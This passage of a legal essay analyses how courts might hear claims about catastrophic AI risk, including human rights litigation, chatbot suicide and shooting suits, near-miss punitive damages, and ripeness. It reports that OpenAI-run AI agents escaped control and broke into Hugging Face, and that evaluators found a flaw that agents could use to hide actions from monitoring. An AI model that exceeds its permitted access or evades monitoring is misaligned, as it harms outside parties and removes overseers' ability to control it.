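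A plaintiff suing over AI would also be asking a human rights body to act on a disputed chance of disaster from a new technology. If its members cannot tell which experts are right, *Bordes* suggests that they will turn her away, though *Cannavacciuolo* suggests that they could at least ask whether the government has properly investigated the risk.

### People who do not exist yet

Climate plaintiffs often say that they are suing for future generations. The Philippine Supreme Court went furthest in accepting such claims in *Minors Oposa v. Factoran* (1993). A group of children, represented by their parents, sued to make the government cancel every timber licence in the country before the forests disappeared. The court held that they could sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for generations to come. But the children had a case of their own, so the court could have let the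 suit proceed without recognising claims for future generations. The ruling also did not cancel any licences.

Other courts have been more cautious. The German court held that the state can have an "objective duty" to protect future generations, although no unborn person yet has a right that somebody could enforce on their behalf. The European Court of Human Rights limited states' duties under the Convention to people who are alive. It added, however, that judges have a further reason to check decisions that will harm future generations, because those generations cannot vote on them.

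Suing on behalf of people not yet born could also harm them. Justice Marvic Leonen of the Philippine Supreme Court warned in 2014 that if such a suit failed, the judgment might bind people who had never chosen the lawyer or the arguments.

Climate plaintiffs claim to represent people who will live on a hotter planet. But if AI causes human extinction, later generations will never exist, and a court may struggle to say whose rights the state has violated. A plaintiff suing over AI risk can mostly avoid this problem if she expects the catastrophe within a few years, because nearly all its victims would be people alive today, including her.

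### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on how likely this is. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a state should not delay measures against serious or irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. They consider this a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment.

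They then combine it with the right to life. Human rights treaties do not directly bind private companies, but they do oblige states to protect people from them. Druzin and colleagues recognise that the *Osman* test is an obstacle, since nobody can prove a real and immediate risk of extinction. They answer that human rights law has moved on:

- In 2018, the UN Human Rights Committee adopted a detailed interpretation of the right to life that covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody ends up dying.
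- In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), the same Committee considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away.
- In an earlier opinion, from 2017, the Inter-American Court told states to take precautions against serious environmental damage without waiting for scientific certainty. It also held that a state can be responsible for harm to people abroad that comes from its territory.

On this view, a state must assess the risk and then regulate how companies develop and operate AI. Druzin and colleagues would also require developers to prove that a product is safe before selling it, although they concede that this reading of the precautionary principle does not have enough international support.

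Parts of this argument are weaker than they look. The islanders in *Billy* won on their rights to home and culture, but a majority of the Committee rejected their right-to-life claim because Australia still had 10 to 15 years to protect them. The 2017 opinion was about the environment, and states still disagree about whether the precautionary principle binds them outside particular treaties. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute over a factory on the River Uruguay, the ICJ held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

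The legal scholar John McGinnis makes a different objection. He thinks regulating AI now would do more harm than good, because AI's benefits are certain and large while the existential risk is speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle who still favours a wide margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. Sunstein's argument supports a legislature that chooses to regulate, but it does not show that a judge may order a legislature to regulate.

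Even a judge who agreed with the whole argument would need to know what to order. Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave open what form the regulation should take. European governments could argue that they have already acted, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Druzin and colleagues object that the Act does not directly confront extinction. But the European Court of Human Rights gives states wide discretion in how they meet their obligations, and a judge would need a standard for finding the Act inadequate.

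### How far the comparison with climate change goes

Plaintiffs suing over AI lack the scientific consensus that helped Urgenda and the Swiss association. Neither Switzerland nor the other governments that took part in *KlimaSeniorinnen* challenged the IPCC's findings. The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, backed by 30 countries and first published in January 2025. It records deep disagreement about how likely a loss of control is. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which a large minority of AI researchers, over a third, thought that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

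A plaintiff can still show that governments know about the danger. Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Two months later, the UK, the United States, China and other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The cousin could quote both statements against her own government, much as the nonprofits in San Francisco quote Sam Altman, but neither statement includes an estimate of how likely the harm is.

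Courts also have no AI targets to enforce. The judges in the Dutch and Swiss cases could compare a government's conduct with percentages and deadlines that it had largely accepted. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI requires its parties to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but it sets no limit on how capable or risky a model may be.

Climate change was also killing people by the time these cases reached court. Heatwaves have caused tens of thousands of early deaths in Europe since 2000. AI agents have escaped their developers' control, as they did at OpenAI in July 2026, but those escapes are not known to have killed anyone.

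AI is an easier case than climate change in one respect, because only a few companies train frontier models and a government knows who they are. The European Court of Human Rights had to adapt its rules for climate change because greenhouse gases come from countless sources, including homes, farms and cars, and a state can reduce them only by changing much of its economy. Regulating a few AI companies would be more like supervising a rubbish tip than replacing a country's energy supply. If a plaintiff could prove that the danger was real, a court could apply the ordinary rules for dangerous activities.

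### Where a first case might start

No court appears to have ruled on a human rights claim over extinction from AI. The Netherlands would be a promising place to bring one, because a foundation there can sue without being a victim. The Dutch state also affects frontier AI by licensing many of the exports of ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A foundation could ask a judge to make the state study catastrophic AI risk before granting more licences. That is a far smaller request than the national climate plan the plaintiffs wanted in *Juliana*. *Cannavacciuolo* also gives some support for a duty to investigate. The state would reply that ASML sells to chipmakers, whose chips have thousands of harmless uses.

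A claimant in London would have a harder time. Britain's Human Rights Act lets only victims sue, and it defines "victim" as the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg does. An association might persuade British judges to follow *KlimaSeniorinnen*, but if it lost, it would have to exhaust its appeals in Britain before going to Strasbourg. The Swiss women in that case first wrote to their government in 2016 and won in 2024, and several generations of AI models could appear in that much time. The Strasbourg court can order emergency measures, but it refused to do so for applicants who feared that CERN's particle collider would destroy the Earth. Germany's Constitutional Court turned away a similar complaint.

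After trying the American courts, the Nevada resident could petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights against the United States. The United States has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, so the Commission would apply an older declaration that the US government does not consider binding. When Inuit from Canada and Alaska petitioned the Commission over American emissions in 2005, it declined to process the petition.

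A government could avoid the problem of standing by asking the UN General Assembly to request an ICJ opinion on AI, as Vanuatu did for climate change. The United States and China could not veto the request, though neither would have to follow the opinion.

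## The view that present AI harms are the way in

The plaintiffs in most of these cases had to persuade a court that they were going to be harmed. If parents blame a chatbot for their child's death and sue the company that made it, no judge will doubt their injury, and they can ask for damages, which courts award every day. On this view, lawyers who worry about catastrophic AI risk should put their evidence into a case like that. To decide whether OpenAI was careless with a teenager, a jury may need to know how the company tests its models, who can overrule its safety staff and what its executives knew. The Nevada resident has no suit of her own to file, but she would benefit if somebody else's suit made that evidence public.

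### The deaths already in court

Megan Garcia's case produced the most important early ruling. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. She sued in federal court in Florida, naming the app's maker, Character Technologies, the company's founders, and Google, which had hired the founders. Her claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

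In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. She also treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, but not for complaints about the ideas it expressed. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury heard the evidence.

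Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco Superior Court that August. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* lists seven claims, including design defect, failure to warn and a violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The family's law firm, Edelson PC (2026), says the model GPT-4o made Adam dependent on it and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

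In January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped *Raine* with similar suits and put them all on hold until a trial judge took over. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) puts the total at 12, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) puts it at 13. The suits appear to still be in the pretrial stage.

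The largest group of suits concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home and six people at a school. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety reviewers saw a credible threat and wanted to alert the Canadian police, but that the company's leaders overruled them. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for contacting the police.

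Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that 41 suits, including ones by the province and the school district, are before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in a California federal court. On 18 November, OpenAI and Altman asked her to dismiss them all. They argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product. Judge Conway had declined to accept similar arguments in *Garcia*, but her ruling does not bind a court in California.

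OpenAI also denies that it had a duty to warn anyone. California's Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) that a psychotherapist may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. One plaintiff, whose wife died in the shooting, relies on that duty. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that none of the more than 10,000 messages on the account mentioned the school.

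Of these cases, Tumbler Ridge has the most in common with a suit over catastrophic risk. The plaintiffs say that a company saw a specific danger to strangers, that its staff wanted to act, and that its managers decided not to. People who fear losing control of AI worry about the same kind of decision, with more lives at stake.

### Where evidence about catastrophe could come in

Discovery is the widest way in. In federal court, a party can demand any material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, even if it would be inadmissible at trial. In the copyright suits brought by news organisations, OpenAI was ordered to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs. OpenAI (2025) objected that the order could not be reconciled with the proportionality rule, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million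 ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

A design defect claim can bring evidence about safety testing into court. Under one of California's tests, from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. An AI company would then have to explain what it tested and which safer designs it rejected. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch before Google. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that this testing was the job of OpenAI's preparedness team, which checks new models for catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons. A suit about one boy's death could therefore lead to the records of the team whose work matters most to the Nevada resident.

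A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company knew, or should have known, about a risk it did not disclose. Punitive damages depend more on what executives were thinking. California allows them if the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. When the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the misconduct or approved it. A plaintiff who wants punitive damages therefore has good reason to ask what Altman believed and when he believed it.

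The Ford Pinto case is the classic example of one injury exposing a wider danger. In 1972, a Pinto burst into flames after another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and badly burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. His lawyers showed the jury Ford's crash tests and its estimates of what a safer fuel system would cost. In 1978, the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars a few months later. But the documents were easy to admit as evidence because they concerned the same defect that had burned Grimshaw.

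### How the evidence gets kept out

An AI company would object that a memo about human extinction does not help a jury decide why a teenager died. Even if the memo is relevant, a judge can exclude it when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Jurors who read about extinction may punish the company for that risk rather than for what happened to Adam Raine. The objection is strong in *Raine* but weaker in Tumbler Ridge, where the plaintiffs could argue that records of how leaders treated other safety warnings show a pattern.

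Companies lose some of these disputes. In a child-safety case brought by a group of states, Meta objected to internal documents on grounds of hearsay, prejudice and several others. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers still let the states show jurors some of their evidence in opening statements, as the Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026) reports.

Lawyers can also obtain evidence that the public does not see, because judges routinely let companies mark documents as confidential during discovery. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI wants the shooter's full chat history to stay sealed, arguing that publication could harm the Canadian police investigation. The province and the school district replied that sealing it would hide more than 4,000 pages, and proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts. The publisher of The Wall Street Journal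 has asked Judge Corley to open the records, and she will hear that request on 17 December.

At the same hearing, she will consider OpenAI's earlier request to have the suits tried in British Columbia. The company argues that the case involves local policing, mental health care, schools and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province answers that the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records are in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). A transfer would make the suits much less threatening to OpenAI, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering and rarely award large punitive damages.

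Arbitration moves a dispute to a private decision-maker, with no jury and usually no public record. AI companies commonly put arbitration clauses in their terms of use. A Texas mother told a Senate committee in September 2025 that Character Technologies had forced her into arbitration under terms her son supposedly accepted at 15. She said the terms capped the company's liability at $100, but the company denied claiming that limit in her case.

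Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such clauses because the user never had a fair chance to see them. A California federal judge refused to send a Grok user's privacy suit to Texas because xAI's sign-up and chat screens did not give clear enough notice of its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. That clause concerned the choice of court, but poor notice can also defeat an arbitration clause. People who never used the product are in an even better position. The children shot in Tumbler Ridge, for example, had not agreed to anything with OpenAI.

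Such cases most often end in settlement, and a company with damaging documents has a strong reason to pay for one. Still, a company may not always want to settle. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed 30 of the Tumbler Ridge suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). But if OpenAI later made a good offer, the families could accept it, and the people hoping for a public trial would have no say.

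### Weil's price for a near miss

A plaintiff who wins normally recovers only for the harm she suffered. Under Weil's proposal for punitive damages after a near miss, the company would also pay for the far larger harm it risked.

Let *E* be the expected harm from the uninsurable disaster, and let *q* be the chance that the company's conduct leads to a smaller accident and a successful lawsuit. If the court sets punitive damages at *E*/*q*, the company's expected payment is *q* × *E*/*q* = *E*. The company then has the same financial reason to reduce the risk as it would if it could pay for the disaster itself.

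Suppose an AI system injures someone, her damages are $5 million, and the chance of a case like hers was 10%. The table values each life at $10 million, which is in the range US agencies have used when weighing the cost of safety rules.

| Disaster risked | Chance | Expected harm | Punitive award | Multiple of her damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million deaths | 1 in 1 million | $10 million | $100 million | 20 |
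| One million deaths | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $10 billion | 2,000 |
| Human extinction (8 billion deaths) | 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $800 billion | 160,000 |

Weil would attach these sums only to some injuries. If several kinds of accident signal a risk of the same disaster, he would put more of the cost on the kinds that, if prevented, would most reduce that risk. An AI agent that deceives its operators and hurts somebody would be a good candidate, but a chatbot that gives one person bad medical advice probably would not.

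A suit against Google shows how hard the line is to draw. Joel Gavalas says that Google's Gemini drew his son Jonathan, 36, into a delusional world and led him to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami International Airport before he killed himself in October 2025. If that is true, many more people nearly died, which sounds like Weil's near miss. But the attack would have been carried out by one deluded man, and Google could afford to compensate the victims.

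The obvious objection is that no witness can tell a jury which figure in the second column is right, and moving from one in a million to one in 10,000 makes the award 100 times bigger. Weil can reply that the present rule also relies on a number, since ignoring the risk treats it as zero. That is fair, but a legislature or an insurer might be better than a jury at choosing a different number.

State law is another obstacle. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, but a company may create a tiny risk of disaster while taking every precaution it knows of. Weil accepts that courts or legislatures would have to drop that requirement. He also favours compulsory insurance, but California and some other states do not let insurers cover punitive damages, so those rules would have to change too. Without insurance, a company could not pay an $800 billion award, just as it could not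 pay for the disaster itself.

The US Constitution is the most serious problem, because the Supreme Court has held that a grossly excessive punitive award violates due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it threw out a $2 million punitive award to a man who had lost $4,000 when BMW sold him a repainted car as new. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the plaintiff's damages would be valid. If the damages are $5 million, nine times that is $45 million, less than 0.5% of the award in the table's second row.

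Weil's best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993). TXO had tried to cheat another company out of oil and gas royalties and caused only $19,000 of harm, but the justices upheld $10 million in punitive damages. The plurality considered the harm that the scheme could have done had it succeeded. They borrowed the example of a man who fires wildly into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, but whom a jury could reasonably order to pay thousands of dollars.

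The Court later limited that idea in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), in which a smoker's widow had won $79.5 million in punitive damages. The justices held that a jury may consider the risk to other people when it decides how badly the defendant behaved, but may not punish the defendant directly for harming them. They added that in cases like *TXO*, the potential harm was to the plaintiff.

That seems to rule out Weil's sum, which is almost entirely the value of other people's lives. If the formula counts only the plaintiff's own life, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction has an expected cost to her of $10, and the punitive award falls from $800 billion to $100. Weil can argue that he wants to price a risk rather than punish a company for injuring strangers. A court might accept this argument more readily if a legislature made the charge a civil penalty paid to the state, but the state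 would then be regulating AI by statute and would hardly need the injured plaintiff.

### Who could sue over the Hugging Face break-in

The suits over suicides and shootings concern what chatbots told people. The 2026 break-ins, such as the July attack on Hugging Face, involved AI agents acting against the wishes of the companies that ran them. That is much closer to the danger the Nevada resident fears.

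Hugging Face is the natural plaintiff. It presumably had to pay staff to investigate, repair its systems and reassure its customers, and those costs are an ordinary injury that supports standing. People whose data was seen by the agents but not misused would have a harder time suing, because in *TransUnion* the Supreme Court denied damages to people who had faced a risk of harm that never happened.

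The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue someone who intentionally accesses its computer without permission and causes at least $5,000 of loss in a year. California has a similar statute. Claims under both statutes depend on who "accessed" the computer, a question the Ninth Circuit addressed in *Amazon v. Perplexity* three weeks after the break-in.

Perplexity offers an AI assistant that can shop for customers. Amazon objected to the assistant entering customers' accounts, and a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. It reasoned that the federal law concerns access by a person and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026), so it was the customer who had accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help.

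The judges relied on the fact that the assistant sent pictures of the customer's screen to Perplexity and received instructions in return, so Perplexity's own servers never communicated with Amazon's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that the court left open a different outcome for agents that have more autonomy or communicate more directly with a website. The court was also ruling only on a preliminary injunction, so the trial judge could still reach another result on fuller evidence.

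Hugging Face could use this reasoning to its advantage. No customer had directed the agents, and OpenAI was running them in its own test. If the user of a tool is the one who gains access, then that user was OpenAI. But the statute also requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant the agents to attack an outside company. If an agent is only a tool, it has no legal intent of its own that could meet this requirement. The California law that stops developers from blaming an autonomous AI would not help either, because it only removes a defence, and the plaintiff would still have to prove intent.

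When a customer is running the agent, *Perplexity* suggests that the customer is the right defendant. An AI company could then argue that the victim sued the wrong party, and a customer who asked for something harmless could argue that he never intended a break-in. If the agent is truly autonomous, nobody may be liable under the hacking statutes.

Negligence is probably the better claim because it does not require intent. Hugging Face would argue that a careful company confines agents capable of hacking to a secure test environment. The obstacle would be the economic loss rule, which often bars negligence claims for purely financial harm. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court used the rule to bar claims by businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak drove residents away. Hugging Face could try to avoid the rule by showing that the agents damaged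 its data or systems. The same evidence would support a claim for trespass to chattels, meaning interference with someone's belongings, because *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) requires proof of harm to the computer or how it works.

The damages might be modest, but the discovery would be more useful than any in *Raine*. To decide whether OpenAI was careless, a court would have to look at how the company contains its agents, how often containment has failed and what its managers did about earlier failures. OpenAI could not easily call documents on these subjects irrelevant, because they would concern the failure that injured the plaintiff.

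### An order has to match the injury

Evidence alone does not stop a training run. The strategy is weakest at the step from a proven injury to an order that would protect everyone else. The leading case on that step is *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983).

In 1976, Los Angeles police stopped Adolph Lyons over a broken tail light. He said that an officer, without provocation, put him in a chokehold until he passed out, damaging his larynx. He sued for damages and for an order against chokeholds except when an officer faced death or serious injury. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that he could sue for the injury he had suffered but could not seek the order, because he could not show a real and immediate threat that the police would choke him again. Justice Marshall, dissenting, pointed out that at least 16 people had died after police chokeholds in the city since 1975, and that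 under the majority's rule nobody could challenge the policy.

The Court has since generalized this principle, requiring a plaintiff in federal court to show standing separately for each form of relief. A clear claim for damages is therefore not enough to seek an injunction. Adam Raine's parents have a clear claim for damages, but a federal judge would ask how ChatGPT threatens them now. They sued in a state court, which *Lyons* does not bind, and asked for measures such as age checks, parental controls and independent audits. Even a state judge would expect the order to relate to how Adam died. Florida and the eight other states have the same trouble connecting ChatGPT's effects on teenagers to a ban on developing new models.

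Courts readily grant orders that fit the harm. In April 2026, a woman asked a San Francisco judge to protect her from her former partner, who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her and had just left a mental health facility. The week after she sued, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Edelson PC, which represents her, says that OpenAI's own safety system had once flagged the man for "mass casualty weapons" and that a human reviewer restored his account. The order protected her from one user and did not change the model.

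Hugging Face could get closer to what the Nevada resident wants. It would still have to show that the agents were likely to come back, and it could point to the many similar incidents in the months since. If it succeeded, a court might reasonably forbid OpenAI to run such agents until the company could contain them, which would slow the development of more capable ones. A cautious judge could choose a narrower order, such as one to keep the agents out of Hugging Face's systems. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal injunctions should generally go no further than needed to give the plaintiff complete relief.

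### Which AI harms reach a judge

In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) and two colleagues studied what federal judges have written about AI. In April 2026, they searched a government database for opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence in the first ten pages. They found 727 and kept the 559 in which AI was central to the dispute. They worked out their categories by hand, then used GPT-5 to sort most of the opinions and checked a sample themselves.

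The largest group, 217 opinions, concerned the use of AI in litigation, such as court papers that a chatbot had written. (The percentages in their summary table imply only 127.) Another 135 were about intellectual property and 86 about consumer protection. Only 38 concerned harmful conduct, the category that includes negligence and physical injury. They found no litigation in the safety and certification category.

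Yu and Hutson's group also compared the opinions with a public database of AI incidents. About 26% of the incidents involved failures or limits of AI systems, a category with no clear counterpart among the opinions. The group argues that this is because negligence law usually requires actual harm, so risks and near misses rarely become lawsuits. It concludes that courts are "poorly positioned to intervene preemptively".

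The study counts only federal opinions, so it misses *Raine* and the attorneys general's suits, and it may miss cases that settled early. It also ends before the summer's break-ins. Even so, its figures give reason to doubt that near misses will bring catastrophic risk into court, because federal courts have hardly ever seen cases about them.

The lawyers who care most about extinction are also not the ones bringing these cases. John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, interviewed 53 people for *Existential Advocacy*, the first empirical study of legal advocates working on existential risk. A Georgetown journal published it in 2024.

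Bliss found that they choose their goals and strategies through formal procedures meant to do the most good and limit bias. He also reports that they struggle to interest lawmakers, who reply that there are "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". A suit over a dead teenager or a hacked company deals with one of these more immediate problems.

Such a suit also creates a conflict between a lawyer's duty to her clients and her concern for public safety. Bliss raises another form of this conflict when he asks how a lawyer can faithfully represent future generations who cannot speak for themselves. The Raines can speak for themselves, and professional rules let them decide whether to settle. If OpenAI offers the family a generous sum on condition that its safety records stay private, their lawyer must pass on the offer and follow their instructions, even if she believes a public trial would make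 everyone safer.

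## When a claim about an unreleased model is ripe

Lawyers' first disagreement about these suits is over how early a court may act. Under a strict reading of *Clapper*, the Nevada resident must wait until the catastrophe is certainly impending, but if risk is itself an injury, she can sue when training starts, or just before. Ripeness doctrine addresses this question directly, although most of its leading cases are about government agencies.

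### Fitness and hardship

In the early 1960s, the Food and Drug Administration required drug makers to print a medicine's generic name on labels and advertisements every time the brand name appeared. A group of 37 manufacturers and their trade association sued before the agency had enforced the rule against anyone. The government argued that they had sued too early. In *Abbott Laboratories et al. v. Gardner*, Justice Harlan (1967) set out a test that courts still use. A judge asks whether the issues are fit for decision now, and how much hardship the parties would suffer if the court waited.

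The drug makers passed both parts of the ripeness test. Whether the statute allowed the rule was a purely legal question, so the Court did not need more facts. The rule was also final, and the agency expected companies to obey it at once, so they had to reprint their labels and advertisements or risk prosecution.

Cosmetics makers lost a companion case on the same day. They had challenged a rule letting the agency suspend services to companies that refused to admit its inspectors. PastPaperHero's study aid *Toilet Goods Ass'n v. Gardner* explains that the rule did not require companies to change anything immediately, and that a company could go to court after a suspension.

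Plans that depend on later decisions usually fail the test. In *Ohio Forestry Association v. Sierra Club* (1998), the Sierra Club challenged a plan that marked about 126,000 acres of a national forest as suitable for logging. Before anyone could cut a tree, the Forest Service still had to choose a site, study the effects and hear objections. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the Sierra Club could wait to challenge a particular logging project.

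*Trump v. New York* (2020) concerned an announced goal. President Trump had told the Commerce Department to exclude unlawful immigrants, as far as feasible, from the population count that decides how many House seats each state gets. Six justices found the case "riddled with contingencies and speculation", because nobody knew how many people the department could identify. The three dissenters thought the declared policy was clear enough to review. The department did not finish the work before Trump left office, and President Biden cancelled the policy.

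A company's announcement that it will build a superhuman model resembles Trump's instruction, because the company may not succeed. The resident has a stronger hardship argument than the Sierra Club, which could sue later, because she says she may be dead by then. But the drug makers faced hardship because they had to change their conduct immediately, and a training run does not require the resident to do anything.

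### Companies, agencies and state courts

The *Abbott* test is less useful in a suit against a private company, because a private company does not issue final rules. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, the Supreme Court treated standing and ripeness as the same question and doubted whether judges may use fitness and hardship to turn away a case that meets Article III's requirements. If the resident sues an AI company, the argument about ripeness will therefore largely repeat the argument about imminence.

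A plaintiff suing an agency usually needs a final action to challenge. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished making its decision, and the decision must have legal consequences. An official's speech about AI safety would not be enough. A missing environmental study is easier to challenge. The Court remarked in *Ohio Forestry* that someone injured by such an omission can sue when it happens, because the claim "can never get riper".

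State courts do not have to follow any of this, but California's Supreme Court used the *Abbott* test in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. California Coastal Commission* (1982). Landowners objected to guidelines on public access to beaches before the commission had applied them to anyone's land, and the court told them to wait. The five AI developers can use that case against the nonprofits in San Francisco, although the nonprofits object to a race already under way.

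### From plan to replacement

How ripe a claim is depends on how far the company has got with the model, and on the danger the plaintiff fears.

When a model is only a plan, the resident may learn of it from an announcement or a filing for investors. She cannot know what it will be able to do, and the company may not know either. Plans can also change before pretraining, the stage in which a model learns patterns from a huge body of data. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), and may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. A suit filed in October to stop the pretraining would probably have been too early.

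Once training starts, the company is doing what the plaintiff objects to. She may not know this, though, and the model's abilities are still changing. Sometimes a company reveals a danger at this point. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). If the plaintiff fears that the company will lose control of the model, her claim is now reasonably ripe. If she fears that a terrorist will misuse it, her claim is still premature, because a terrorist cannot use the model unless someone steals it or gives him access.

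A company may then use a model internally for months. Outsiders know least about this stage, yet the July attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was running in its own tests. Some evidence does become public. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research said in October that they had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

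A plaintiff who waits for a model to be released before suing may never get the chance. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some of their unreleased models may never reach the public. The companies could still use those models to build better ones. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to create its successors, although its chief executive had recommended 60 to 90 days. Someone who fears self-improving AI would therefore have two weeks to go to court, and would need to know when those two weeks began.

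Once the model is released, outsiders can test it, so a claim about misuse is no longer premature. Release is late for the resident who fears a loss of control, because the company has already been running the model for some time. If the company also publishes the model for download, a judge cannot order everyone who copied it to give it back.

When a developer replaces a model, a claim for a court order about that model alone usually ends. Anyone the model injured can still seek damages, but a plaintiff who wanted to prevent harm has to start again with a claim about the new model.

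A dispute over a training run may continue after the run ends. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the government had already obtained the tapes the church wanted to keep from it. The Supreme Court held that the case was not moot, because a judge could still order the government to return or destroy its copies. Similarly, the resident could ask a judge to forbid the company from running the finished model.

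### What happened in 134 days

Even a short case like *Hunt v. OpenAI* moves slowly by comparison. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, Hunt filed his suit on 6 May 2025 and replaced his complaint on 22 May. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit on 17 June and filed its reply on 29 July. After some extra filings, Judge Otake dismissed the suit without a hearing on 17 September, 134 days after Hunt filed it. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August, day 93 of the case.

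According to the research group Epoch AI, a leading model stays at the top for a median of about seven weeks. Hunt's first round lasted 19 weeks, nearly three times as long, and produced only a ruling that the court could not hear his case. OpenAI's own latest flagship update also took less time than Hunt's first round, launching 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, according to the Chinese outlet 钛媒体's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*.

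Hunt's case did not become moot when GPT-5 came out, because he had sued over OpenAI's products in general. The nonprofits in San Francisco also avoided naming a model. On 12 November, they asked for an order against anything more capable than the best system each company had that day. Five days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). If the nonprofits had sued only to prevent that release, they would have lost most of their case within a week.

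A broad claim is less fit for decision because the judge has to rule on models that nobody can describe yet. A plaintiff who names one model gives the judge something definite to examine but may run out of time. The best compromise is probably to challenge a practice that carries over from one model to the next, such as testing hacking agents without secure containment.

### When the company stops by itself

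If the resident sues in time and the company then halts the training run, the company will argue that the case is moot. Under the rule on voluntary cessation, a defendant that stops its conduct after being sued must show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to start again.

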